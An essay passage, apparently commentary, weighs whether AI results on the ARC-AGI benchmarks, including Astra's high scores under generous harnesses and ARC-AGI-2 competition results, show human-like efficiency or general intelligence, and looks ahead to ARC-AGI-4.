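ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should pass with the standard harness, where the model has to decide what to write down. No model in the table has done so. Constantin likewise credits the harness, not the model, for Astra's 99.9%. One reply is that people remember their own reasoning from one move to the next, so a harness that preserves the model's reasoning removes a handicap that the human players never had. That seems persuasive for this harness, but less so for another set-up that ARC Prize tried, in which Astra could write and run its own code, since the human players had no such tools.

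ARC Prize had also expected AI to remain less efficient than people even after it could solve the games. With the more generous harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. However, its best run cost about $19,000, while people received roughly $13 per game, so the run would have had to cover nearly 1,500 games to match the human cost per game. Whether Astra learns "as efficiently as a human" depends on whether the definition measures efficiency in actions or in money.

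Systems now do well on the older ARC-AGI-2 too. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%. The 2026 winner scored 91.25%, and a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard. A model that small is surely not close to general intelligence, which supports ARC Prize's view that doing well on these puzzles isn't sufficient for it.

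The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* argued, after AI systems beat the first ARC-AGI test, that developers were overpowering it as they had earlier benchmarks. If so, passing is weaker evidence of general intelligence than the test's designers hoped, but the claim that an AGI must be able to pass is unaffected. ARC Prize responds that the tests are meant to be replaced, because each measures whatever gap remains between AI and people.

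The next version, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will test whether systems can create new ideas. According to Faisal, the mathematician Levent Alpöge has already worked with Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If Claude does badly on the new test, evaluators should check whether the test missed an ability that Claude has already used, at least with a skilled partner, before concluding that AI can't invent anything.
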